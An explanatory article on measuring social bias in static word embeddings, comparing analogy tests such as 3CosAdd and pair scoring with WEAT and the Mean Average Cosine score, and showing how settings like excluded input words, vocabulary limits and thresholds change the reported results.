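# Measuring bias in word embeddings: analogy tests, the Mean Average Cosine score, and why they disagree

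## Word vectors, cosines and what "bias" means here

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a vector, or list of numbers, which a computer program calculates from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. People write about nurses and engineers, or about churches and mosques, in different contexts, so the vectors also carry traces of the writers' assumptions about women, men, Christians and Muslims. Two common ways to measure these traces are completing analogies ("man is to doctor as woman is to ...") and averaging how close the words for a social group are to the words of a stereotype, as the Mean Average Cosine score (MAC) does. Both methods use the same few arithmetic operations.

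### From text to vectors

The simplest way to build such a table is to count how often each word in the vocabulary appears near a given word, perhaps within four words on either side. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give in *Speech and Language Processing*, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times and near "digital" 5 times, while "computer" occurs near "cherry" twice and near "digital" 1,670 times. Each row of counts is already a vector, but an unwieldy one, with an entry for every word in the vocabulary, most of them zero.

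Word2vec, a software package from 2013, produces much shorter vectors. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced its two training methods in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* and got good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. One of the methods, skip-gram, gives every word a random vector of, for example, 300 numbers, and then works through the text. At the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", it pairs "apricot" with its real neighbour "jam" and with a few words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy" and "matrix". For each pair it computes the dot product (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results) and converts that into a probability that the pair is genuine, 1 / (1 + e^(−dot product)). It then shifts the vectors slightly so that the probability rises for "jam" and falls for "Tolstoy" and "matrix". After millions of such shifts,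 the user keeps the vectors and no longer needs the probabilities. The program holds two vectors per word, one for the word as centre and one for the word as neighbour, and users either add them or discard the neighbour set.

Two words that share neighbours can therefore end up close even if they never appear together. This matters for stereotypes because people tend not to mention what they expect. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", so a plain count of pairs would make nursing look like a male job. In the embedding, "nurse" is still closer to the female words.

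GloVe, the other widely used method, begins from the full table of co-occurrence counts. The project page, Stanford NLP Group's *GloVe*, uses the words "ice" and "steam" as its example. "Solid" appears near "ice" more than near "steam", and "gas" the other way round, while "water" appears often near both and "fashion" rarely near either. What separates ice from steam is therefore the ratio of the two probabilities, in which "water" and "fashion" cancel out. GloVe's training aims for vectors whose dot product equals the logarithm of the words' probability of co-occurrence. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so (leaving aside some correction terms)

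(ice − steam) · solid ≈ log [ P(solid near ice) / P(solid near steam) ]

and the difference between two word vectors ends up holding the information about how the two words differ in use.

Word2vec and GloVe embeddings are static, meaning that each word has one fixed vector. "Mouse" has the same vector whether it refers to the rodent or the computer device. A contextual model such as BERT, a neural network that processes the whole sentence, computes a new vector for every occurrence of a word, so the two senses can have different vectors. There is therefore no single vector for "nurse" until someone chooses which sentences, and which layer of the network, to take it from.

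### Closeness and direction

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The formula divides their dot product by the product of their lengths:

cosine(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Suppose "nurse" is the vector (3, 4) and "she" is (4, 3), both invented for illustration. Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and each has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, here 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, here 0.04. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Frequent words tend to have longer vectors, so a raw dot product would make them look close to everything. Using real counts of how often words appear near "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between "information"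 and "digital" and 0.018 between "information" and "cherry".

Cosine similarity falls as cosine distance rises, and published papers sometimes mislabel them. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MAC, calls it a mean average cosine similarity, but the "cos" in its formula is the cosine distance.

A cosine is a single number, so it can't capture every way two words relate. "Man" and "woman" are similar because both describe human beings, but they are opposites in another respect. Subtracting one vector from the other, number by number, should remove what the words share and leave what differs. If that difference is gender, other pairs that differ in gender should leave roughly the same remainder. To a fair degree they do, and man − woman is close to king − queen. Analogy tests rely on this regularity. Bolukbasi and colleagues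 found that in vectors trained on Google News, man − woman is also close to computer programmer − homemaker.

The difference between two word vectors can also be used to rank other words. When the same researchers ranked occupations along she − he, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. However, a difference may not isolate the one property the tester had in mind. According to Jurafsky and Martin, vector arithmetic works well for frequent words and for certain relations, such as countries and their capitals, but less well for many other relations.

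### Identity words and attribute words

A bias test needs two kinds of words. Identity words name or signal a social group, such as "she", "mosque" or the first name "Shaniqua". Attribute words stand for traits, jobs or stereotypes, such as "nurse" or "greedy", and the test measures how close they are to the identity words. Gender, race and religion are identity dimensions, and each needs its own identity words.

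"Brother" is nearer to "man" than to "woman" because it is male by definition, which is not a concern. But "nurse" is not female by definition, and Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that its unequal distances from "man" and "woman" suggest bias. They don't count closeness to "woman" alone as evidence, because "nurse" is also fairly close to "man", since all three words refer to people.

Research papers use different names for the two sorts of words, and sometimes use the same names the other way round. Manzini and colleagues call the identity words "targets" and the stereotype words "attributes". Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, call the gender words "attributes" and the occupations "targets". The names can even switch within one set of tests, such as the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks whether one group of words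 is closer than another to one of two contrasting lists. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) set out its ten standard versions in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, and two of them appear in the last rows of the table below.

| Source or test | Identity words | Their name there | Attribute words | Their name there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzini and colleagues | church, synagogue, mosque | targets | violent, liberal, conservative | attributes |
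| Schröder and colleagues | he, man, she, woman | attributes | engineer, doctor, nurse, teacher | targets |
| WEAT, career and family | male and female names | targets | career and family words | attributes |
| WEAT, mathematics and arts | male and female terms | attributes | mathematics and arts words | targets |

This inconsistent terminology can lead to mistakes in calculating MAC. Schröder and colleagues restate the formula with "bias attribute sets" where Manzini and colleagues use stereotype words. A programmer who used the restated formula, but interpreted its terms as the rest of that paper does, would swap the two word lists. It is safer to identify each list by the words in it than by its label.

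### Three things people call bias

"Bias" can mean an association in the vectors, an association that is unfair or false, or harm that a system does to people. Analogy tests and MAC scores measure only the association in the vectors.

An association between words is a geometric fact about their vectors. If "secretary" has a higher cosine with "she" than with "he", anyone with the vector file can confirm it, regardless of their opinions.

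The vectors alone cannot show whether the association is unfair or false, because that is a judgement about the world. Some associations do track something real. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, used tweets from 2018 to train a separate embedding for each of 99 countries and 51 American regions (the states and Washington, D.C.). They then compared official statistics with how far words on various themes leaned towards the female side. In American regions where threat words such as "dangerous" and "toxic" leaned more female, women earned less relative to men, and the leaning accounted for about half the variation in the pay gap between regions (R² = 0.51). This figure probably overstates the link, because it is the highest from 45 pairings of theme and statistic in the American data, and the procedure could first prune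 the word lists for fit on a fifth of the regions. But random word lists never got above 0.08, so there does seem to be a link.

An association can also have the right direction but be too strong. Jurafsky and Martin describe work by Garg and colleagues, who found that the cosines between occupation words and women's names tracked the actual share of women in those occupations across the twentieth century, but that the embeddings exaggerated the imbalance. Other associations have no fact to be checked against. Jurafsky and Martin also report that GloVe vectors put "Leroy" and "Shaniqua" closer to unpleasant words, and "Brad" and "Courtney" closer to pleasant ones. Even an accurate association may be unfair to act on. For example, a woman plumber shouldn't be ranked lower because most plumbers are men.

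Word vectors can cause harm only through a system that somebody uses. Jurafsky and Martin separate allocational harm, where a system hands out jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harm, where it demeans or ignores a group. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine that uses word vectors to answer a query for computer science doctoral students at one university. Two students' pages are identical except for the names John and Mary. Because the vectors place computing terms nearer to male names, John's page would rank higher. For a difference in cosines to cause this harm, the search engine has to use the vectors, the name has to affect the ranking, and nothing else in the system may cancel the effect.

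Many researchers now skip the vectors and test the finished system. Schröder and colleagues object that such a test mixes bias from the vectors with bias that the task introduces, so researchers cannot tell which one caused the result. The result is also weak evidence about any other system that uses the same vectors. Someone choosing between embeddings with no particular product in mind still has reason to measure the geometry, provided they report the result as a measurement of geometry.

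### Who still measures static embeddings

Contextual models long ago replaced static embeddings in leading language technology, but social scientists still use static embeddings to study the text itself. Ono and colleagues survey these uses, which include association tests on clinical notes, legal opinions, court proceedings and two centuries of writing about social groups. In *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, Plisiecki (2026) explains why static embeddings suit this work. With one vector per word, a researcher can average the vectors for a list of words, take the direction between two averages, and check what that direction means by looking at the words nearest to it. Contextual vectors mix meaning with syntax, punctuation and word frequency in proportions that change from layer to layer, and there is no rule for choosing which layer to measure. Static vectors have the drawback of blending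 all of a word's senses, but Plisiecki thinks that modelling can sometimes recover them.

Static vectors also take less computation than contextual ones, and many language tasks still use them, according to *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, a 2026 study of debiasing static vectors. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) make a similar case for using them in settings with few resources. Stanford released the new GloVe vectors that they describe in July 2025.

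The vocabulary of that release makes it more useful for bias testing. The 2014 vectors from Wikipedia and newswire have no entry for "nonbinary", "latinx", "bipoc" or "transwoman", so a test that uses those words cannot run on them. However, about 74% of the text behind the new Wikipedia-and-newswire set, by size, is news from 1994 to 2010, which the team counted twice to balance Wikipedia's growth. A stereotype in those "2024" vectors may well come from the 1990s. A second set, from web pages, Reddit and books, draws on more recent text.

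Other researchers have adapted WEAT to newer models, with versions for sentences, images, speech and generated video. They all use the cosine, which is less reliable when a model's vectors all point in similar directions (anisotropy). Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, returned to the gender direction instead. They trained a Dutch BERT model on 508 books, found the direction that best separates the vectors of male and female words, and fed the model 5,148 short sentences such as "The woman is a plumber". If the model takes the context into account, the vector for "plumber" in that sentence should fall on the female side.

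The profession's vector matched the gender in the sentence in 82.5% of stereotypical cases but only 43.7% of anti-stereotypical ones. Dutch grammar makes these figures harder to interpret, because many job titles have a separate female form and the unmarked form was historically male. But the gap remains when the form stays the same. With a woman as subject and an unmarked job title, the vector matched in 60% of cases for jobs that mostly women do and 9% for jobs that mostly men do. The model is small, and Klein and colleagues limit their conclusion to its internal representations. They did not test whether a translation program built on it would translate the plumber as a man.

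## Running an analogy test and reading its answers

An analogy test searches for a missing word by relying on the similarity between vector differences such as man − woman and king − queen. The tester supplies three words, A, B and C, and a program looks for the word D that best completes "A is to B as C is to D". Many people have taken the answer "nurse" for the input "he", "doctor" and "she" as proof of a stereotype in the vectors, but how much it proves depends on settings that published examples often leave out.

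### Three formulas

The most common formula is 3CosAdd. For "man is to doctor as woman is to ...", a run has five steps:

1. Choose which words the program will search, and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Compute b − a + c, here doctor − man + woman.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the result and every word d in the vocabulary.
4. Delete the three input words from the ranking.
5. Read off the word with the highest cosine.

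Because all the vectors have length 1, the ranking is the same as for a sum of three cosines:

3CosAdd: find the d with the highest cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

In the doctor query, the last two terms are the candidate's cosine with "woman" minus its cosine with "man". This difference score measures how far the candidate leans towards the female word. A candidate can therefore rank high because it is close to "doctor", because it leans female, or both.

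3CosMul multiplies and divides the same cosines instead of adding and subtracting them:

3CosMul: find the d with the highest cos(d, b) × cos(d, c) / (cos(d, a) + 0.001)

Levy and Goldberg proposed the multiplicative score in 2014 so that a single large term could not dominate the result. Two negative cosines would multiply to a positive number, so Bolukbasi and colleagues' version adds 1 to each cosine first.

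In both formulas the tester has to pick "doctor". Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted a method that finds both words of a pair by itself. Their program takes only two seed words, such as "she" and "he", and scores every pair of words b and d in the vocabulary:

S(b, d) = cos(a − c, b − d) if |b − d| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

A pair scores high if the difference between its words is nearly parallel to the difference between the seeds. The threshold δ (delta) limits how far apart the two words may be. Without it, the best partner for most words would be "her", because "her" is much more feminine than a word picked at random. Raising the threshold changes the pairs from near-synonyms to loosely related words.

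Bolukbasi and colleagues set δ to 1. For vectors of length 1, this means an angle of at most 60 degrees, or a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. That is demanding, given that random pairs of words in the same Google News vectors have an average cosine of 0.13, according to *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020).

The three formulas can give different answers for the same vectors. The cosines in the next table are invented. The pair score also depends on the cosine between "man" and "woman", which Zhang and colleagues measured as 0.77.

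| Candidate | cos with "doctor" | cos with "woman" | cos with "man" | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| physician | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| nurse | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| doctor | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0 |

If the program excludes "doctor" as an answer, 3CosAdd picks "physician", while 3CosMul and the pair score pick "nurse". If the program allows "doctor", 3CosAdd and 3CosMul pick it. The pair score still picks "nurse", because doctor − doctor is a vector of zeros, which has no direction, so the program gives "doctor" a score of 0.

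### What people made of the generated pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran their pair scoring on the Google News vectors with "she" and "he" as seeds and took the top 150 pairs. Ten US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then judged whether each pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. For 72 of the pairs, at least five workers said the analogy made sense. The researchers counted 29 pairs (19%) as stereotypes and say the cut-off for this was also five votes, but in their appendix 29 pairs have six or more stereotype votes and 38 have five or more.

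| Pair (she–he) | Workers who found it appropriate | Workers who saw a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| midwife–doctor | 1 | 10 |
| sewing–carpentry | 2 | 9 |
| nurse–surgeon | 1 | 9 |
| hairdresser–barber | 6 | 5 |
| handbag–briefcase | 8 | 3 |
| queen–king | 10 | 0 |
| kinda–guy | 1 | 0 |

About half the pairs, then, differ in gender by definition, and a smaller share reflect stereotypes. The 19% describes only the top 150 pairs from one formula, not the bias of the embedding as a whole, and a longer or shorter list would give another percentage. Six workers saw a stereotype in "giggle–chuckle", but without a baseline of votes on randomly matched pairs, it is hard to know how often people would see one in any two similar words set beside "she" and "he".

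For a second set of judgements, which didn't involve analogies, ten workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The researchers compared these ratings with the word's position along she − he and found a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order. GloVe vectors trained on web pages also gave a similar order of occupations, with a correlation of 0.81. This is better evidence that the vectors carry common stereotypes, because it doesn't depend on a search for the best-matching word.

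### A multiple-choice version

A test with fixed options removes some of the freedom in an open search. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, built such a test, called SemBias. Each item has four pairs of words:

- a pair that differs in gender by definition, such as "waiter–waitress"
- a stereotyped pair, such as "doctor–nurse"
- two pairs with similar meanings and no gender, such as "dog–cat" and "cup–lid"

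In the test described in *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023), the program computes the difference between the word vectors in each pair and picks the pair whose difference has the highest cosine with he − she. The tester reports how often the program picks each type of pair. An embedding counts as less biased if the program picks definition pairs often and stereotype pairs rarely.

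For ordinary GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, Zhao and colleagues found that the definition pair won 80.2% of the time, the stereotyped pair 10.9%, and the two neutral pairs 8.9% between them. Random guessing would pick the stereotyped pair 25% of the time and a neutral pair 50%. So the stereotyped pair won less often than it would by chance, but more than twice as often as either neutral pair.

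The 440 items are weaker evidence than 440 independent items would be, because they combine only 22 definition pairs with 20 stereotyped ones. Zhao and colleagues also report results for the 40 items that use two particular definition pairs. On those items, the same GloVe vectors scored 57.5% for definitions, 20% for stereotypes and 22.5% for neutral pairs. The stereotype figure was nearly double that for the full set only because of which two definition pairs the items contained.

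An embedding can also score well on SemBias and still contain a strong stereotype, because the test measures only whether definitional gender outranks stereotyped gender, not how large the stereotyped part is. For example, if "waiter–waitress" has a cosine of 0.6 with he − she and "doctor–nurse" has 0.5, the definition pair wins and the item counts in the embedding's favour.

Anyone comparing published SemBias results should check them against the original table. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2019) repeats the GloVe figures correctly but swaps two figures for one altered version of GloVe. It lists 9.5% for stereotypes and 6.4% for neutral pairs, where Zhao and colleagues have 6.4% and 9.5%.

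### Why the answer is never "doctor"

The fourth step of the procedure deletes the input words from the ranking. The original word2vec code, Bolukbasi and colleagues' code, and gensim, a widely used Python library for word vectors, all do this. As a result, the program can't answer "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", whatever the vectors are. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, argue that it is unfair to call an embedding biased for failing to give an answer the code forbids. They think few people outside the field know about the rule, and that many inside it don't either.

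The rule exists because the search works badly without it. In the doctor query, the 3CosAdd score of "doctor" is its cosine with itself, which is 1, plus its difference score. Another word can score higher only if its difference score exceeds that of "doctor" by more than 1 minus the cosine between the two words. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) derive essentially this condition for analogies in general in *Analogies minus analogy test*.

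The condition is very hard to meet. Zhang and colleagues computed difference scores for 48,088 common words using ten gendered pairs and found a standard deviation of 0.053. A word whose cosine with "doctor" is 0.6 would have to lean female by 0.4 more than "doctor" does, a gap of more than seven standard deviations.

Accuracy on the standard set of 19,544 analogy questions, such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to ...", drops sharply when the program is allowed to return input words. In the preprint of their article, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) found that it fell from 0.74 to 0.21 with 3CosAdd and from 0.75 to 0.47 with 3CosMul. The program usually repeated the second word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found a similar drop for GloVe vectors, from 71.85% to 19.42%.

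The best-known examples of bias change too. The next table gives the answers Nissim and colleagues got from the Google News vectors. For the last column, they also removed the vocabulary limit Bolukbasi and colleagues had set.

| Query | 3CosAdd, input words excluded | 3CosAdd, input words allowed | Pair scoring, original settings | Pair scoring, limits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
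| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer | no answer | schoolteacher |

3CosMul gave the same answers as 3CosAdd in all six cases. "Nurse" appears only with "he" and "she". With "man" and "woman", 3CosAdd gives "gynecologist", so the answer also depends on the gendered pair. Under its original settings, the pair scoring has no answer for "computer programmer" because Bolukbasi and colleagues kept only the 50,000 most frequent entries, and the phrase ranks 57,255th. The "homemaker" analogy in the title of their paper came from 3CosAdd.

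Allowing the input words does not make the test fair, though. Nissim and colleagues call the new answers "arguably less biased", but the same setting produces "man is to king as woman is to king". The usual search returns "queen", so the vectors do encode the difference between "king" and "queen", but the unrestricted search misses it. It could miss a stereotype about doctors in the same way. Because "doctor" can't be returned when input words are excluded and almost always is when they are allowed, we can't learn much about bias from either result alone.

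The rule makes sense for questions whose four words should all differ, as with most countries and their capitals. It fails even for some ordinary facts. Singapore is both a country and its capital, and the past tense of "split" is "split".

### Vocabulary and threshold

The answer can also depend on how many words the program searches and on the threshold δ in the pair scoring. Nissim and colleagues varied both for "man is to doctor as woman is to ...", and part of their table follows. The original settings were 50,000 words and a threshold of 1.0.

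| Words searched | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 1.0 | δ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | doctors | nurse | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 | doctors | nurse | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 500,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

The same question about the same embedding gets six different answers here, from the harmless "doctors" to the stereotypical "nurse". "Gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent entry, so a limit of 50,000 words only just excludes it. Neither Bolukbasi and colleagues nor Manzini and colleagues explain why they chose that limit. There is also no good way to tune the threshold, because a bias query has no correct answer to tune it against.

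Cleaning the vocabulary can also remove candidate answers. Bolukbasi and colleagues discarded entries that contained capital letters, digits or punctuation, or that had 20 or more characters, which reduced their vocabulary from 50,000 entries to 26,377.

A tester who sees only the top answer, "gynecologist", also can't tell whether it reflects who does the job or who the patients are. A gynecologist can be a man, but the patients are women. The top ten answers to this query with 3CosAdd also include "obstetrician" and "midwife", so the analogy may be "doctor for men, doctor for women". When Nissim and colleagues asked "man is to doctor as dog is to ..." with input words allowed, they got "veterinarian", which here clearly means a doctor for dogs.

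### Three versions of one table

*Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, the paper that introduced MAC, shows how much these choices can matter. Manzini and colleagues released three versions in 2019 that differ only in their analogies, and Nissim and colleagues examined all three.

For the first version, the team meant to ask "black is to criminal as caucasian is to ...". By mistake they asked "caucasian is to criminal as black is to ...", so the program computed criminal − caucasian + black instead of criminal − black + caucasian. They found "police" among the top answers and reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", a phrase that is still in the paper's title. The actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police", the opposite of the stereotype. The team confirmed the mistake to Nissim and colleagues.

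The reversed query still produced a usable example, which is not so surprising. "Police" and "criminal" appear in similar contexts, so "police" can rank high whichever group comes first, and the tester then interprets the result to fit their expectations. The mistake did not affect the paper's MAC scores because the team calculated them from word lists, not analogies.

The second version corrected the direction and had new examples, including "black is to criminal as caucasian is to lawful". The president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed analogies from this version in his opening speech at the field's main conference that year. Manzini and colleagues describe two safeguards in the second version. They trained five word2vec embeddings on the same text, about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users, and kept only analogies that appeared in all five. Then they ran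 each analogy backwards. For the example above, they asked "caucasian is to lawful as black is to ..." and kept the analogy only if "criminal" was among the top ten answers.

Training several embeddings is useful because an analogy that appears in only one of five runs may be an accident of word2vec's random starting vectors. But all five runs use the same text and formula, so an error in the formula will show up in all of them.

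The backward check is weaker than it looks because "lawful" and "criminal" are both legal words, and their closeness raises the score in either direction, whether or not race has anything to do with it. A better check swaps the groups and keeps the other word, as in "black is to lawful as caucasian is to ...". If "criminal" ranks just as high there, it does so because the two legal words are close, and the result is not evidence of a racial association. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed this problem with 3CosAdd, which often supports both an analogy and its opposite when the best remaining answer is merely a near neighbour of the given word.

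For the third version the team changed most of the words in the queries. Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the second and third versions using the team's own five embeddings. They couldn't tell which formula the team had used, so they tried all three. The closest match was 3CosAdd with input words allowed. The next table gives some of the results, where position is the rank of the reported answer, averaged over the five embeddings.

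| Version | Query | Reported answer | Average position | Highest-ranked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second | Jew : journalist, Muslim : ? | terrorist | 1.6 | terrorist, purportedly, journalist |
| second | caucasian : lawful, black : ? | criminal | 2.0 | lawful, criminal, defamation |
| second | Muslim : regressive, Christian : ? | conservative | 9.2 | regressive, progressive, milquetoast |
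| third | Asian : laborer, black : ? | landowner | 3.0 | laborer, landowner, fugitive |
| third | black : homeless, caucasian : ? | servicemen | 211.6 | homeless, Somalis, unemployed |
| third | Christian : familial, Muslim : ? | warzone | 7,172 | familial, domestic, marital |

The rankings partly support the second version. The usual rule excludes input words, so an answer at position 2.0, just behind the input word, moves up to first place. "Terrorist" ranks high even when input words are allowed. But "conservative" was around ninth, behind "progressive", which would have suggested the opposite stereotype about Christians. In the third version, four of the six reported answers were outside the top ten with every formula. "Warzone" ranked 7,172nd on average, below thousands of unreported words.

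The team may have used a formula or setting that the paper doesn't describe, so this doesn't show that they made the answers up. They write only that they used the analogy task of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Either way, readers can't check an example without knowing how to produce it. Anyone free to search the first few thousand answers can find a stereotype about any group, and probably a favorable description as well.

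### What would an unbiased answer be?

"He is to actor as she is to ..." has a correct answer, "actress", because the question is about word forms. English has no such answer for "Man is to doctor as woman is to ...", except perhaps "doctor". Nissim and colleagues argue that someone who claims bias should be able to name the unbiased answer. They say the tester should not ask the question if the unbiased answer is an input word and the code excludes input words.

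Queries about race and religion are often worse. One of the third version's queries was "Jew is to greedy as Muslim is to ...", and the reported answer was "powerless". The tester has already put a stereotype into the query, and it is hard to think of any word that would complete it without bias. Even "generous" would be a stereotype. The program's answer is therefore not evidence that the embedding is biased.

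A tester can avoid this by writing down, before running the query, which answers would count as biased and which would not. If every possible answer would count as biased, an analogy is the wrong test. It is better to compare how close "greedy" is to the words for each religion, because equal closeness would be a neutral result.

### Similar words and parallel differences

Even when a query is carefully worded, the formula mostly finds words similar to B. "Man" and "woman" are each other's nearest neighbours in the Google News vectors, so adding one and subtracting the other moves the "doctor" vector a relatively short distance. Zhang and colleagues show that as A and C get closer together, the target b − a + c approaches b, so the best answer is a neighbour of B, whatever the relation between them.

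To show this, they asked "man is to apple as woman is to ..." and got "apples". They then took 550 pairs of words with no connection to gender from the standard analogy set and put the first word of each pair into the same query. The program returned the second word for 22% of the pairs, and for 76% of those whose second word was a plural, even though plurals are no more feminine than singulars.

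They also argue that "homemaker" is the answer for "computer programmer" because the two are similar, with a cosine of 0.50, and not because of gender bias, but similarity alone can't explain the answer. If it did, the answer would be the nearest neighbour of "computer programmer", and 0.50 is not especially close, since the 550 ordinary pairs averaged 0.62. Any words closer to "computer programmer", presumably including "programmer", must have scored lower because they lean less towards "woman". Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked occupations along she − he, without using an analogy, and "homemaker" was the most female. The answer is probably a kind of work because of similarity, and "homemaker" in particular because of gender, but the analogy alone can't separate the two effects.

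Fournier and colleagues split the score to see how much each part contributes. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the 3CosAdd score of a candidate d in the doctor query is

doctor · d + (woman − man) · (d − doctor) + (woman − man) · doctor

The first term is the similarity between the candidate and "doctor". The second increases as the step from "doctor" to the candidate gets closer to parallel with the step from "man" to "woman", which is what an analogy is supposed to test. The third is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. The researchers computed the three terms for forty relations, such as countries and capitals or singulars and plurals, with up to fifty word pairs each. The similarity term was large, and the parallel term was always positive but almost always smaller.

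Schluter doubts that the parallel differences should be there. Because training groups words by context, the nationalities end up in one group and the languages in another. Nothing in that process requires the difference between "Danish" and "Dane" to match the difference between "French" and "Frenchman". Swapping the vectors of "Dane" and "Frenchman" would leave the average similarity within the group unchanged but break the analogies.

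She also warns about the diagrams that often accompany analogies, in which parallel lines join the word pairs. If a researcher projects two tight clusters of words onto two dimensions, the lines between the clusters will look roughly parallel even if the pairing is arbitrary, so such a picture is not evidence of an analogy.

Scaling the vectors also affects accuracy. Schluter's GloVe vectors have an average length of about 5 before scaling. When she skipped scaling, accuracy fell from 71.85% to 65.32% for vectors of 300 numbers, and from 46.24% to 20.58% for vectors of 50.

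Fournier and colleagues agree that the standard test is flawed, but they don't agree that the regularities are an accident. They propose two replacement measures. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the differences of all pairs in a relation, such as Paris − France and Beijing − China. A positive score doesn't show that the pairings are consistent, because countries and capitals form two clusters, and even Beijing − France would point roughly from the country cluster to the capital cluster. So they also shuffle the pairs, matching each country with the wrong capital, and test whether the true differences are more parallel than the shuffled ones. This gives the pairing consistency score, which is 0.5 if true and shuffled pairs look alike and 1 if they separate perfectly. They found consistent pairings in several popular embeddings, but they tested grammatical and factual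 relations, not stereotypes.

The same shuffle would be useful for stereotypes. Suppose the pairs are "nurse–surgeon" and "sewing–carpentry". If "nurse–carpentry" is as parallel to she − he as "nurse–surgeon" is, the vectors contain no special link between nurses and surgeons, and show only that "nurse" and "sewing" lean female while "surgeon" and "carpentry" lean male. Most questions about bias concern these leanings, which a difference score for each word measures directly, without an analogy.

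### What to report

Analogies are still a quick way to look for associations worth measuring properly. A published analogy is only checkable if the tester states:

- the formula, and whether the vectors were at length 1
- whether the program could return the input words, and ideally the answers both ways
- the vocabulary, including any limit on word frequency and any words removed in cleaning
- for pair scoring, the threshold, with the answers at nearby values
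- the full top ten in order, and not only the answer that illustrates the point
- the answers to the query with the two groups swapped

In the best-known example, which uses the Google News vectors and 3CosAdd, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." gives "homemaker" when the input words are excluded and "computer programmer" when they are allowed. Limiting the vocabulary to 50,000 words removes "computer programmer", so the query can't run. A full report would also include the rest of the top ten and the answer to "woman is to computer programmer as man is to ...". If that answer were also "homemaker", the example would be no evidence of a gender stereotype.

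## Calculating the Mean Average Cosine score and knowing what it misses

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and the Mean Average Cosine score (MAC) both average cosines, so they don't need a search for the best-matching word. The tester lists identity words and attribute words, computes the cosine for every pair and averages the results. WEAT compares the averages for two groups, while MAC combines all the cosines into one average, which causes most of its weaknesses.

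### WEAT and its two groups

WEAT begins with a difference score for each word. For a word w and two lists A and B, the score is

s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

The word can be an occupation, with lists of male and female words, or it can be "he", with two lists of stereotypes. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) gives a small example of the second case, with two words in each stereotype list. "He" has cosines of 0.6 and 0.7 with one list and 0.2 and 0.1 with the other, so its difference score is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. "Man" scores 0.3, "she" −0.3 and "woman" −0.6.

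The effect size then compares two groups of words, X and Y:

effect size = (average difference score in X − average difference score in Y) / standard deviation of the difference scores in X and Y together

For the four words above, this is (0.4 + 0.45) / 0.444, or about 1.92. The standard deviation here divides by the number of words. Dividing by the number of words minus one would lower the result to 1.66, so when the lists are short, it is worth checking which version a package uses.

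A permutation test checks whether the gap could be due to chance. The tester pools the words from X and Y and splits the pool into two groups of the original size in every possible way. The p-value is the share of splits that produce a larger gap than the real one. Two groups of two words allow only six splits, so even a perfect separation would prove little, but two groups of eight allow 12,870. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, point out that this test can confirm a stereotype but can't prove there is none.

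WEAT's formula compares only two groups. Manzini and colleagues studied three racial groups and three religions, and they argue that gender isn't binary either. They had extended Bolukbasi and colleagues' method for removing gender associations to handle several groups, and wanted to test whether the extension worked. Running WEAT on every pair of groups would give three effect sizes for three groups and ten for five, and some might rise while others fell. MAC gives one number for any number of groups because it doesn't contrast the groups with each other.

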